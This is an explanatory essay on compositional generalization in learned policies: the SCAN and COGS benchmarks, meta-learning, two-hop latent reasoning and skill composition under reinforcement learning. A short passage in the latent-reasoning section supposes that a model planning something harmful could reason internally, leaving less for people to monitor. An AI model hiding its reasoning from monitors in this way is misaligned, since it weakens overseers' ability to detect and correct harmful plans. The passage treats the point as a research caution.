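# Are new situations made of familiar parts? Compositional generalization and the safety of learned systems

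## What it means for a new situation to be made of familiar parts

Compositional generalization is the ability to respond correctly to new combinations of familiar parts. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) gives the example of a pink elephant, which anyone who knows the concepts "pink" and "elephant" can picture at once. Linguists and psychologists study this ability in people, and engineers want it in learned policies, which are trained systems that map observations, and any instruction, to an action or output. A household robot, a driving system and a language model are all learned policies in this sense.

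Safety work needs the ability because nobody can show a system every situation. Suppose that driving situations vary along ten factors, such as weather, light and road layout, and that each factor can take ten values. That makes 10 billion different situations, which would take about 317 years to test at one a second, but only 100 values. If a policy could learn to handle each value and then combine what it had learned, the training it needed would grow with the sum of the number of values per factor rather than the product. *Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026), a paper on robot control, derives a bound of this form for tasks whose factors act independently. On this view, a rare event such as a tyre lying in the road in fog at dusk is less alarming than it looks, because even if the training data lacks that combination, it includes tyres, fog and dusk.

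The idea is much older than machine learning. Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian scholar of language, wrote in the nineteenth century that language must "make infinite use of finite means". In *The Galilean Challenge*, the linguist Noam Chomsky traces it back to Galileo, who marvelled at how much people can convey by rearranging twenty characters on a page. Chomsky says there was little to add until the mathematicians who founded computability theory showed how a finite object such as a brain could generate an infinite variety of expressions.

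Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, used the idea to argue against neural networks as a model of the mind. Their opponents doubted that human abilities are infinite, so Fodor and Pylyshyn chose a premise that was harder to deny. They called it systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. No native speaker of English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who had only memorised an enormous phrase book, however, could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Vocabulary is not systematic in this way. A person can know the word "cat" and have no idea what to call a deciduous conifer, because each word has to be learned separately.

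Systematicity also requires a word to contribute approximately the same meaning to every expression in which it occurs. Idioms break this rule. Knowing what "man", "kicked" and "bucket" mean does little to help someone understand "the man kicked the bucket". Fodor and Pylyshyn treat idioms as exceptions, though they grant that nobody knows exactly how compositional natural languages are. A safety engineer has less freedom to set exceptions aside, because some of them may be accidents.

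François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library and the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, states this hope for the whole world as the "kaleidoscope hypothesis" in the *Future of AI* chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*. He writes that a fairly small number of "atoms of meaning" is enough to describe the universe and that "everything around you is a recombination of these atoms", much as a few glass beads and some mirrors produce endless patterns. In a 2024 talk transcribed by Metacast, he also applies the idea to "any domain in particular", which would include driving. He argues that intelligence could not work otherwise, because no amount of it would help anyone face a future that shared nothing with the past. A person from the seventeenth century who saw a jet plane could at least describe it as a large, loud metal bird that does not flap its wings.

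Calling a jet a "metal bird" is good enough for talking about it, but doesn't help anyone decide where to stand when the engines start. Chollet also doesn't list the atoms, so it is hard to say what observation would count against the hypothesis, because whenever one set of atoms fails, somebody can look for finer ones. The hypothesis is better read as a working assumption than as a finding. Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, reject the idea that human intelligence comes from "merely mechanically recombining what came before". Like Chollet, they describe reasoning as breaking the unknown into familiar pieces, within the limits of what fits together, but they deny that the pieces are enough.

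### Three claims in one

Someone who says that a rare event is only a new combination of common parts is making three claims, and each can fail separately.

- The world claim: the situation really does break down into familiar parts, and the right response follows from them by a rule that already held in training.
- The learning claim: the policy has learned those parts and that rule, and not some other pattern that gave the same answers in training.
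- The safety claim: if the policy behaves safely on each part, it behaves safely on the whole.

The world claim fails for idioms. Even when a reader has correctly learned every word and every rule of grammar, an idiom means something different from its literal reading. Fodor and Pylyshyn mention another case in a footnote, where "the flag is red, white and blue" does not imply that the flag is blue.

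Arithmetic problems are made of familiar parts, but a learned system can still fail to recombine those parts reliably. Column addition breaks down entirely into ten digits, a small table of sums and a rule for carrying. According to Chollet, a Transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) trained on hundreds of thousands of written sums will reach very high accuracy but keep making occasional mistakes, because it interpolates between sums it has seen and never encodes the procedure. He concludes that classic deep learning models cannot recombine what they know after training. That conclusion applies to fewer systems now, because the same chapter describes a shift in 2024 to systems that search, or adjust themselves, while they work on a problem. One of them, OpenAI's o3, scored 76% on Chollet's puzzles, and 88% with more computing power, while scaled-up models without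 such methods had reached about 10%. Each policy therefore has to be tested to find out whether it has learned to recombine what it knows.

The safety claim can fail even when the other two hold. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot arm the task of putting one object into a container and then a second object into a different container. The instruction named only the second container, so the policy had to choose the first. Any of the four containers is acceptable for the first object considered alone. But because the two containers must differ, a violation can be detected only by checking both placements together.

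Safety margins work the same way. A car might keep 10 metres of stopping distance in reserve. Rain uses up 6 metres of that reserve, and darkness also uses up 6 because the car detects obstacles later. The car stops with 4 metres to spare in either condition alone, but 2 metres too late on a rainy night. The two effects simply add up, but the outcome changes from safe to unsafe because safety depends on a threshold, which two amounts can exceed together even when each is below it alone.

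### A two-by-two example

A small calculation shows what a policy can and cannot work out from the parts. Let f(a,b) be the right speed on a road that is dry (a = 1) or wet (a = 2), by day (b = 1) or at night (b = 2). Suppose the right speed is 100 km/h on a dry road by day, 80 on a wet road by day and 90 on a dry road at night. A policy trained on these three situations must now choose a speed for a wet road at night.

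If the right speed is a sum, f(a,b) = g(a) + h(b), with one term for the road and one for the light, the three known speeds fix the fourth:

f(2,2) = f(2,1) + f(1,2) − f(1,1) = 80 + 90 − 100 = 70

The first term equals g(2) + h(1), and the second equals g(1) + h(2). Subtracting f(1,1), which equals g(1) + h(1), leaves g(2) + h(2). *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) shows more generally that where an additive function can be extended to an unseen combination, its value there is a weighted sum of values already seen, with weights that add up to one. Here the weights are 1, 1 and −1. An additive rule over ten factors with ten values each contains only 91 independent numbers (a baseline, and nine adjustments for each factor), so 91 well-chosen situations would determine the rule's value in all 10 billion.

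Now add a term k that is zero everywhere except on a wet road at night:

f(a,b) = g(a) + h(b) + k (only if a = 2 and b = 2)

The right speeds in the three training situations are still 100, 80 and 90, whatever the value of k, but the right speed in the fourth is now 70 + k. If headlight glare off wet asphalt hides the lane markings, k might be −30 and the right speed 40. The three observations are compatible with 70, 40 or a standstill in the fourth situation. A million more drives in the three familiar situations would make the estimates of 100, 80 and 90 more precise but provide no information about k.

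The term k is an interaction, meaning that the right response to one part depends on which other parts are present. Data from the missing cell would reveal k, and a strong enough assumption might replace that data. The choice of assumption matters even when the effects combine by a simple rule. If rain cuts the right speed by a fifth, night cuts it by a tenth, and the effects multiply, the right speed on a rainy night is 72. Adding the effects would give 70, and the three training situations fit both rules equally well.

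Good performance in training is no evidence that a policy has handled this problem. Lippl and Stachenfeld analysed kernel models, which are statistical models that predict from the similarity between inputs and approximate neural networks under certain conditions. They considered inputs whose similarity depends only on how many components they share. With two components, such a model can fit every interaction in its training data by learning a separate term for each pair. It has no such term for an unseen pair, so it only adds together one value for each component. These models therefore cannot infer that A is equivalent to C from the fact that A is equivalent to B and B to C, because that conclusion is not a sum of one value for each item.

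Some interactions can be recovered under extra assumptions. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, predict the effect of drug combinations from the responses to single drugs. Their method uses the whole spread of responses, not only the average, because in their model random variation enters before the interaction takes effect, so the spread reveals the interaction's shape beyond the doses tested. The guarantee holds if the real process has that form, which the single-drug data alone cannot establish. A milder hope is that most things do not interact. *AnyGoal* (2026), a paper on predictive models for control, points out that when each mechanism depends on only a few features of a scene, a scene can be new as a whole and still give every mechanism inputs it has met before. For example, the colour of a cyclist's jacket may well make a scene unique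 without changing how the brakes work.

### What the training data cover, and who lists the parts

Two terms describe how much of a space of situations a set of examples reaches. Single-value coverage means that every value of every factor appears at least once. Pairwise coverage means that every pair of values from two different factors appears together at least once. The table applies both to three driving factors. Training set A has single-value coverage with two situations, and training set B has pairwise coverage with four. (The last row adds a kind of weather that neither set contains.)

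| Weather | Light | Other road user | Training set A | Training set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | day | car | seen | seen |
| dry | day | cyclist | new combination | new combination |
| dry | night | car | new combination | new combination |
| dry | night | cyclist | new combination | seen |
| rain | day | car | new combination | new combination |
| rain | day | cyclist | new combination | seen |
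| rain | night | car | new combination | seen |
| rain | night | cyclist | seen | new combination |
| snow | day | car | new part | new part |

A situation is a new combination if all its parts occurred in training but never together. It has a new part if at least one of its parts never occurred in training. A policy trained on set B that meets a cyclist on a rainy night at least has experience of rain, night and cyclists. Neither policy has experience of snow, so neither has anything to recombine when it meets snow, like the speaker who lacks the word for a deciduous conifer.

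Single-value coverage does not guarantee that a policy will handle new combinations of those values correctly. In set A, rain, night and the cyclist always appear together. A policy that slows down for darkness and a policy that slows down for rain therefore behave identically in both training situations, but the one that slows down for darkness drives too fast on a wet afternoon. *AnyGoal* makes the general point that two mechanisms can agree on all the training data and disagree on a new combination. In the earlier example, ten situations would be enough to include all 100 values, but too few to determine the 91 numbers in even the simplest rule for combining them.

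Set B does better. If the right response is additive, the four situations in Set B determine the response to the other four combinations of the same values. Set B also contains every pair that makes up the rainy night with the cyclist: rain at night, a cyclist in the rain, and a cyclist at night. But it can't reveal an interaction that needs all three, such as glare from a wet road that hides an unlit cyclist. Even when a pair is present, the data may not show its effect. An additive rule for three two-valued factors has four unknown numbers, so it will fit any four responses to these situations perfectly, even if rain and darkness interact. Test engineers use pairwise coverage for a more modest purpose, which is to choose sets of test cases, called covering arrays, in which every pair appears at least once.

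All of this assumes a list of parts, which someone has to choose. In *LongComp*, a study of how well models predict the movements of traffic, Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) use the terms closed-world for new combinations and open-world for new parts. They describe each situation by an "ego" context (the road user's own motion, lane and nearby signs) and a "social" context (the other road users nearby). They chose the features and set the number of groups at 11 for each kind of context, and a clustering algorithm then did the sorting. With 5 groups or 50, some situations would move between closed-world and open-world. The available data also limited the choice of features, since large driving datasets mostly lack information on a driver's experience or state of mind, for example. They regard weather and time of day, the obvious factors in the table above, as surface-level features that miss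 much of what makes driving difficult.

Redrawing the list of parts can make an interaction disappear. Fodor and Pylyshyn do this with "feed the chicken" and "chicken to eat", where "chicken" seems to change its meaning with its context. They argue that the word has two meanings in English, the animal and the food. If the dictionary lists them separately, the rule that words keep their meaning still holds. An engineer could likewise treat "wet road at night" as a single road condition. The term k would then be an ordinary property of that condition, and the fourth cell of the two-by-two example would become a new part instead of a new combination, although nothing on the road had changed. The claim that an incident involved only familiar parts can therefore be checked only against a list written before the incident.

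## Made-up commands: the SCAN experiments

In SCAN, a learned policy translates commands in simplified English into sequences of actions. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, generated its 20,910 commands from a small grammar with 13 words and six actions. One command and its output are:

jump opposite left and walk thrice → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

"Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, "thrice" repeats an action three times, and "and" joins two sequences. SCAN has no idioms, and every command has exactly one correct output. The world claim from the previous section therefore holds by construction, and any error must come from what the policy learned.

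Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs of recurrent network, a type of neural network that reads a sentence one word at a time and was then standard in machine translation. They split the commands into training and test sets in several ways.

| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | a random 80% | the other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | those needing up to 22 actions | those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
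| Added primitive: "turn left" | "turn left" alone, and commands built from the other actions | longer commands that use "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Added primitive: "jump" | "jump" alone, and commands built from the other actions | longer commands that use "jump" | 1.2% |

The networks could do well on the random split without training on most of the commands. One got about 93% of new commands right after training on only 4% of the total. But even a random 2% sample included every command without "and" or "after" that the test required, about eight times each on average, so the network's task was mostly to join familiar clauses.

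The "jump" split has single-value coverage, since every word occurs in training, but "jump" never occurs beside another word. Anyone who knows "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" would expect to understand "jump twice", but the networks almost never carried out such commands correctly. Lake and Baroni attribute the contrast with "turn left" to the training outputs. The action LTURN appears in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks were trained on its combinations with other actions. JUMP appeared only as the answer to "jump". One network they examined had not learned that "jump" is the same kind of word as "run". Its representation of "run" was very similar to that of "look" (0.73 on a scale where 1 means pointing the same way), while the closest match for "jump" reached only 0.15.

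Perhaps the training data contained too little evidence that "jump" combines with other words as the other verbs do. To check, Lake and Baroni added some longer "jump" commands to the training set. With eight of them, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The networks could learn the pattern, but only gradually, and only by training on the kind of combinations that a rule would have let them handle without examples.

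In the "turn left" test, one network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left", so success on a harder command did not guarantee success on an easier one. On the length split, networks failed partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the best one to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

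### Practice on invented languages

Six years later the same researchers changed the training instead of the network. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, called their method meta-learning for compositionality. Meta-learning means training a system on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. It works as follows:

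1. A program invents a small language. Four made-up words each stand for one coloured circle, and three others are functions that repeat or rearrange the circles of the words around them.
2. The program writes 14 study examples with their answers, and up to 10 queries.
3. A small Transformer receives a query and all the study examples as a single input and produces a row of circles. Training then adjusts its weights towards the target answer.
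4. The next episode uses a different language, so the network cannot get by on memorised word meanings. There are 100,000 training episodes.
5. For the test, the researchers freeze the weights and supply study examples from a language that they kept out of training.

They gave one such language to 25 people recruited online. In one version, "dax" meant red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. The word "blicket" put the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it, and "kiki" swapped what came before it with what came after it. "Wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green, and "wif blicket dax kiki lug" meant blue, green, red, green. The participants learned each function from two demonstrations and then answered new queries with the examples still on the screen. They got 80.7% right, and 72.5% when the answer was longer than any they had studied.

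The network scored 82.4% and 77.8% on the same two measures. These averages are close to the human ones partly because the researchers had replaced the right answer with a typical human mistake in about a fifth of the training queries, a share they chose to match the measured human accuracy. The network's most systematic run made no errors when it gave its single best answer to each query, which is a better sign of its ability. The same type of network, trained only on the 14 study examples, got nothing right in ten runs. Unlike the successful network, the people had not practised on 100,000 invented languages first, but they had used a real language all their lives.

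Lake and Baroni also adapted the method to SCAN. An ordinary Transformer got 99.27% of the "jump" test wrong, and meta-learning cut that to 0.22%. They shuffled the meanings of the verbs and directions from episode to episode, so the network practised commands like "jump twice" while "jump" stood for some other action. Because the researchers chose which words to shuffle, the training procedure gave the network the information that "jump" belongs with "walk" and "run", which the recurrent networks had failed to find in the data. The new method got every command on the length split wrong. Lake and Baroni conclude that it works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, but does not automatically handle forms of generalization it has not practised.

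Later tests found failures even within that range. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, took a released network trained without the human-like mistakes and gave it 100 random new queries in the language from the human experiment. They tested each query with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 queries right every time and 25 wrong every time. On the other 24, the result depended on which word stood for which colour, which should not matter. The network could learn a word for repeating something a given number of times if that number was between two and eight, the range in its training, but not if it was one or nine. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect people to do better on the new items, but they did not test any people.

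Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) report the clearest failure in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. Their retrained network scored 95.2% on the standard test. But 178 of the test's 200 languages used a set of three rule forms that had already occurred together in training, so most of the novelty was in which word meant what. They then taught the network two functions in the same episode, one that reversed its arguments and one that kept them in order, and tested it on queries that alternated between them. For the pattern reverse, keep, reverse, they also tested the inner expression and the final step separately. The network got both of these right in 98.8% of cases and the full query right in none. It usually answered as if all three functions reversed their arguments.

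Every rule form and length in those queries was within the training range. The network would have passed a certification that tested each step separately. Since it could do each step, it could probably have answered most of the queries by working out the inner expression first and then applying the last function to the result. Current language models commonly write out intermediate results, and the next section covers their ability to combine facts and skills.

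### COGS, CFQ and pretrained models

SCAN's best-known successors use more natural language. In Kim and Linzen's *COGS* (2020), a policy translates English sentences into logical formulas. According to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), 18 of its 21 kinds of test are lexical and three are structural. A lexical test puts a known word in a new position. For example, "hedgehog" is only ever a subject in training and becomes an object in the test. In a structural test, a phrase like "on the plate" modifies the object in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"), and a similar phrase modifies the subject in the test ("The pizza in the oven burned").

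According to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026), the first Transformers tested on COGS scored 96–99% on familiar kinds of sentence but 16–35% on the generalization tests. Structural accuracy was close to zero, and making the networks as deep as 32 layers did not help. In CFQ, a benchmark by Keysers and colleagues (2020), models translate questions such as "Who directed Elysium?" into database queries. Its hardest splits keep the individual elements about equally common in training and test while making their combinations as different as possible.

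Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained the pretrained language models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on these tasks. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate the right output piece by piece, with a version that added reinforcement learning, which rewards complete answers. Across the methods, the models scored 81–84% on COGS and averaged 79–84% on CFQ. On SCAN, they scored 69–79% on "turn left" but only 12–23% on the length split, where reinforcement learning brought the largest gains. The best length-split score, 23.4%, is only slightly above a recurrent network's score from 2017.

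The 23.4% score doesn't reflect how close the outputs were to being correct. They included 98% of the kinds of action they should have, and 92% of positions fitted the correct pattern. But these sequences are at least 24 actions long, and a robot that makes one wrong turn early on carries out the remaining actions in the wrong place.

Both models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so the leading models of 2026 may score higher. They may also beat the 58% that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored in 2023 on the task from the human experiment. Specialised systems do much better on SCAN. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.6% for a design trained on random grammars, with no SCAN examples. But a plain two-layer Transformer scored zero on "jump" in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026). A system's design and training greatly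 affect its score, even though the task's rules fit on one page.

The variety of the training data also matters, and can matter more than the amount. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) studied the structural test with the pizza in the oven. Adding 60% more sentences of the kinds already in the training set left accuracy at about 2%. In another experiment, they used a new kind of noun phrase, as in "a man painting the spaceship". When these phrases appeared as both subjects and objects, accuracy rose from zero to 32% on average, though it varied widely between runs. When they appeared only as subjects, accuracy was 0.2%. The researchers argue that a network needs evidence that different noun phrases are interchangeable before it will put one in a new position.

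Some researchers consider the structural tests unfair because the training sentences do not determine the right answer. Moisio and colleagues reply that people understand unfamiliar structures all the time, so it is reasonable to expect the same of a model. The dispute matters less for safety, because a deployed system has to act in unfamiliar situations even when its training does not determine the right action.

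### Prior exposure and artificial grammars

Pretrained models may have seen the benchmarks during training, since Lake and Baroni put SCAN online and the text used to train language models comes largely from the web. Even a model that has never seen a test item may have learned its structure. Moisio and colleagues discuss an experiment by Jabbar and colleagues (2025) in which pretrained models easily handled the COGS sentences that networks trained from scratch get wrong. The withheld combination was not new to the pretrained models, because ordinary English is full of subjects like "the pizza in the oven".

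A high score from a pretrained model is therefore weak evidence that it can recombine parts, though it may be good evidence that it will handle similar sentences. Prior exposure can't easily explain a low score, because it should have raised the score. Llama, for example, did poorly on the long SCAN commands, even though it may have seen them before. Invented languages with randomly assigned words avoid most of the problem of prior exposure, but Willkomm and colleagues found that such a language can still be familiar in nearly everything except its words.

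The other objection is that a toy grammar decomposes because somebody wrote it that way. This is right, so even a perfect score on SCAN can't support the world claim. It shows only that a policy can find and apply rules where they exist. Failures are more informative, since they show that a policy can miss the rules even when the rules have no exceptions and every part is familiar.

SCAN's small size may also make networks look worse than they would with richer data. It has only four verbs of the "jump" kind, which gives a network little evidence that verbs form a class. When Patel and colleagues (2022) added more verbs to the training set, networks generalized to "jump". Driving data are far more varied than SCAN, so a 99% failure rate in SCAN is not a reason to expect the same rate in driving. But more verbs help in SCAN because "twice" does exactly the same thing to each of them, whereas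 the effect of rain varies from road to road.

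## Language models combining known facts and known skills

To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", a language model needs to know that John Lennon performed the song and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question because the model has to identify Lennon first and then his spouse. The model can write a sentence about Lennon before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. If it has to answer at once, it can only combine the two facts internally, which is called latent reasoning.

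The answer to a two-hop question always follows from its two facts, so the world claim holds. Researchers can check that a model knows both facts by asking for each one separately. But questions about famous people are a poor test. Many web pages mention Ono and "Imagine" together, so a model could learn that association directly without combining the two facts.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They wrote 693 pairs such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", using ordinary words as names, and fine-tuned four language models on them. The two facts in a pair never appeared in the same document. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without written reasoning, so that the models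 had practice at combining facts. For the other 243 pairs, the models were trained only on the separate facts and then tested on the combined questions.

The models, which included Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, recalled the single facts perfectly and did well on the combined questions when they could reason in writing. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. For the two models whose answer probabilities were available, the right city was about as probable as a random choice from the other answers.

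The result for Llama 3 8B depended on how it had come by the two facts:

| Source of the two facts | Accuracy without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, in separate documents | 0% |
| Fine-tuning, always in the same document | above zero |
| The prompt, mixed with facts about ten other pairs | above zero |
| One from fine-tuning, one from the model's original training | about 20% |

The same-document result may not involve any combining. When "Russ" and "Showing" always occur in the same short text, the model can learn to go straight from one to the other. Accuracy fell to chance when facts about ten other pairs separated the two relevant facts.

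The last row is better evidence. Llama learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and already knew who created Scala. No document connected that person with Scala's creator, so the model could only beat chance by combining the two facts. It knew the second fact about 65% of the time, so perfect combining would have scored about 65%. The actual score was 20%, roughly a third of that. *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that language models lack a general capability for latent two-hop reasoning. The version that includes the 20% result dropped that conclusion.

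The first row is the worrying one for a deployed system. Suppose a company fine-tunes a warehouse assistant on one notice that shelf 12 holds a solvent called Norvex and another that Norvex must be kept away from heat. The assistant could pass a test on each notice and still do no better than guessing when asked for an immediate answer on whether a heater can go next to shelf 12. Letting it reason in writing would probably solve the problem.

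### Why a single pass can fail

A Transformer is a stack of layers. To produce each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word), it passes information through the stack once, from the first layer to the last. Earlier research suggests that the network stores a given fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. Balesni and colleagues explain what this means for the question about "Imagine":

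1. If the network stores "Imagine → Lennon" around layer 10 and "Lennon → Ono" around layer 20, a single pass can use both facts. Lennon's name is available by the time the second lookup happens.
2. If the two facts are the other way round, Lennon's name only becomes available at layer 20. The layer that could have used it is already behind, and information can't flow backwards.
3. If the model writes "Lennon" down, the next pass starts again from the first layer with his name in the input, so the order of storage no longer matters.

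Under this account, models should get about 50% of the questions right if the network stores facts at random depths, because the facts would be in the right order about half the time. They should do better if the network stores some facts in more than one place. But models scored zero when the facts came from separate documents.

Balesni and colleagues tested this account directly. They taught Llama the first facts by changing only its lower layers, and the second facts by changing only higher layers. Even with the facts stored in the right order, the model's latent answers stayed close to chance. They also rewarded the model for representing the connecting person midway through its computation. It learned to do so for the training questions but not for new ones. Storage order may still matter, but it can't be the whole explanation.

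The researchers guess that the network learns "Hay" in two unconnected roles. "Russ is married to Hay" trains it to produce the name as an answer, and "Hay was born in Showing" trains it to recognise the name in a question. The internal signal it uses to produce the name may not help it recognise the name. If so, the failure resembles the one with "jump" in SCAN, where the networks had seen the word in only one position. The researchers leave open why the network can combine two facts when at least one comes from the original training.

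### Newer models do better

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) tested later models on facts they already knew, using questions designed so that memorised associations would help little. One two-hop question was who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

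| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the network more positions at which to compute before it replies. Without them, Gemini answered 46% of the two-hop questions and 18% of the three-hop questions correctly. Gemini's figures are less certain than the others because users can't switch its reasoning off. Greenblatt counted any reply with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning was hidden.

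The models were better at adding up several facts than at following a chain of the same number. That fits the layer account, since a network can look up the numbers for a sum in parallel but has to take the steps of a chain in order. Much of the remaining difficulty seems to come from recalling facts. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions.

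Success on a single question can overstate a language model's ability. In 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle with questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Euler died plus the number of faces on a cube. (Euler died at 76, so the answer is element 82, lead.) Gemini 3 Pro answers this question correctly about 80% of the time, but it scores only 36% on a larger set of similar questions. Opus 4.5 scores 7% on that set.

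Newer models may score higher than these, but latent reasoning is still very hard for smaller models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained networks from scratch and found that two-hop answers began to beat guessing only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage. So the ability is real, but it appears only at large scale, and for now it fails after a few steps. A certifier can't assume that a model has it because an earlier or larger one did. Opus 4, for example, did better on Greenblatt's questions than its successor, Opus 4.5.

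More latent reasoning has a drawback for safety as well as benefits, because people have less to monitor when a model can combine facts without writing down its reasoning. Balesni and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions about monitoring from trivia questions, since a model planning something harmful might have most of the relevant facts in its context.

### Teaching models to combine skills

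A skill is a procedure that a model can carry out on many inputs, so combining skills means feeding the result of one into another. Much of the recent work on combining skills uses reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model anything new or only makes it more likely to use abilities it already had.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using functions that transform strings of letters as the skills. For example, if f reversed a string and g doubled its last letter, then g(f(abc)) would be "cbaa". The model first learns the functions one at a time. It then trains by reinforcement learning on problems that combine two of them, and is tested on combinations it has never seen.

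The model learned to solve the new combinations, and it solved some that chained more functions than any in its reinforcement training. The ability carried over to a different kind of task, on which the model had learned the individual skills but had never practised combining them. When the researchers used the same data for ordinary next-token training, in which a model learns to predict text, the model gained none of these abilities. They conclude that reinforcement learning can teach a model to compose, which would be a new skill and not just a preference among skills it already had.

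This is good evidence for the learning claim in a setting where the world claim holds by design. The function g does the same thing to a string whether a person typed it or f produced it, so there are no interactions to discover. The model had also practised combining functions, though not the particular combinations in the test.

Earlier practice at combining skills seems to matter a great deal. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to solve individual algebra problems and then went through reinforcement learning on chains of three to five of them. It improved substantially on these chains if its earlier training had included some two-part chains, but without them it did not improve at all, even though it had every separate skill. The paper notes that this is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues, whose model seems to have needed less prior practice.

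Two other studies support the same conclusion. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but that models which had mastered two skills almost always failed on problems that needed both. In *Composition-RL* (2026), practice on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% for the smallest model and from 58% to 78% for the largest. None of these experiments produced reliable combining from separate drills alone, so the disagreement is mainly about how early practice at combining skills has to start.

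How well a model combines skills depends on the structure of the combination as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the Countdown game, in which a player uses arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to produce kinds of solution that were absent from training, but they mastered balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before lopsided ones. They remained unreliable on expressions that nest to the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)), even compared with other expressions of the same depth. A test that counted only the skills and the number of steps would miss this weakness.

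Combinations of skills are also much rarer than single skills in the text that models learn from. In *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) started from 4,000 instructions that each needed one skill. Adding 500 examples that each needed two skills raised a model's score on WildBench, a test of complex instructions, from −23 to 24. GPT-4o scores 59 on the same test.

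### Drills on parts, drills on wholes

The most direct comparison comes from *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its tasks are operations on data structures, which programs use to store information. The simplest is a list. Starting from [1, 2, 3], a model might have to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1. Positions count from zero, so the answer is [2, 5, 4, 3]. The researchers trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on single operations and another on whole sequences, for the same number of training steps. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems went up to 30.

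They compared three kinds of combination:

- When a task repeated one operation many times, the copy that had trained on single operations improved only slightly.
- When a task mixed insertions and deletions, that copy improved little or not at all.
- When a task split into branches whose results the model later had to merge, its accuracy soon fell to almost zero as the problems got longer, although it performed almost perfectly on the separate steps.

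The copy trained on whole sequences did much better on all three, and it was about as good at single operations as the copy trained only on those. It still got much worse as the branching problems grew.

He and colleagues explain the difference with a bound on the probability of failure. Let ε be the model's error rate on single operations, measured on the mix of operations in its training data. For a task with T steps,

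probability of failure ≤ C × ε

The factor C depends on how well the training data match the situations that arise during a whole task. Each situation's ratio is the number of times it is expected to come up in a faultless run divided by its share of the training data, and C is the largest of these ratios. If the match is perfect, C equals T, so a model with an error rate of 1% will fail on at most 20% of 20-step tasks. If some situation is common in whole tasks but rare in the training data, C is larger and the guarantee is weaker.

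In a simple worst case, a model has to insert the numbers 1 to 20 into an empty list, one after another, and gets every insertion right except the last. It scores 95% on a test that weights the 20 separate insertions equally, yet fails the whole task every time. The separate scores are accurate, but their average doesn't show that every run includes the insertion the model gets wrong.

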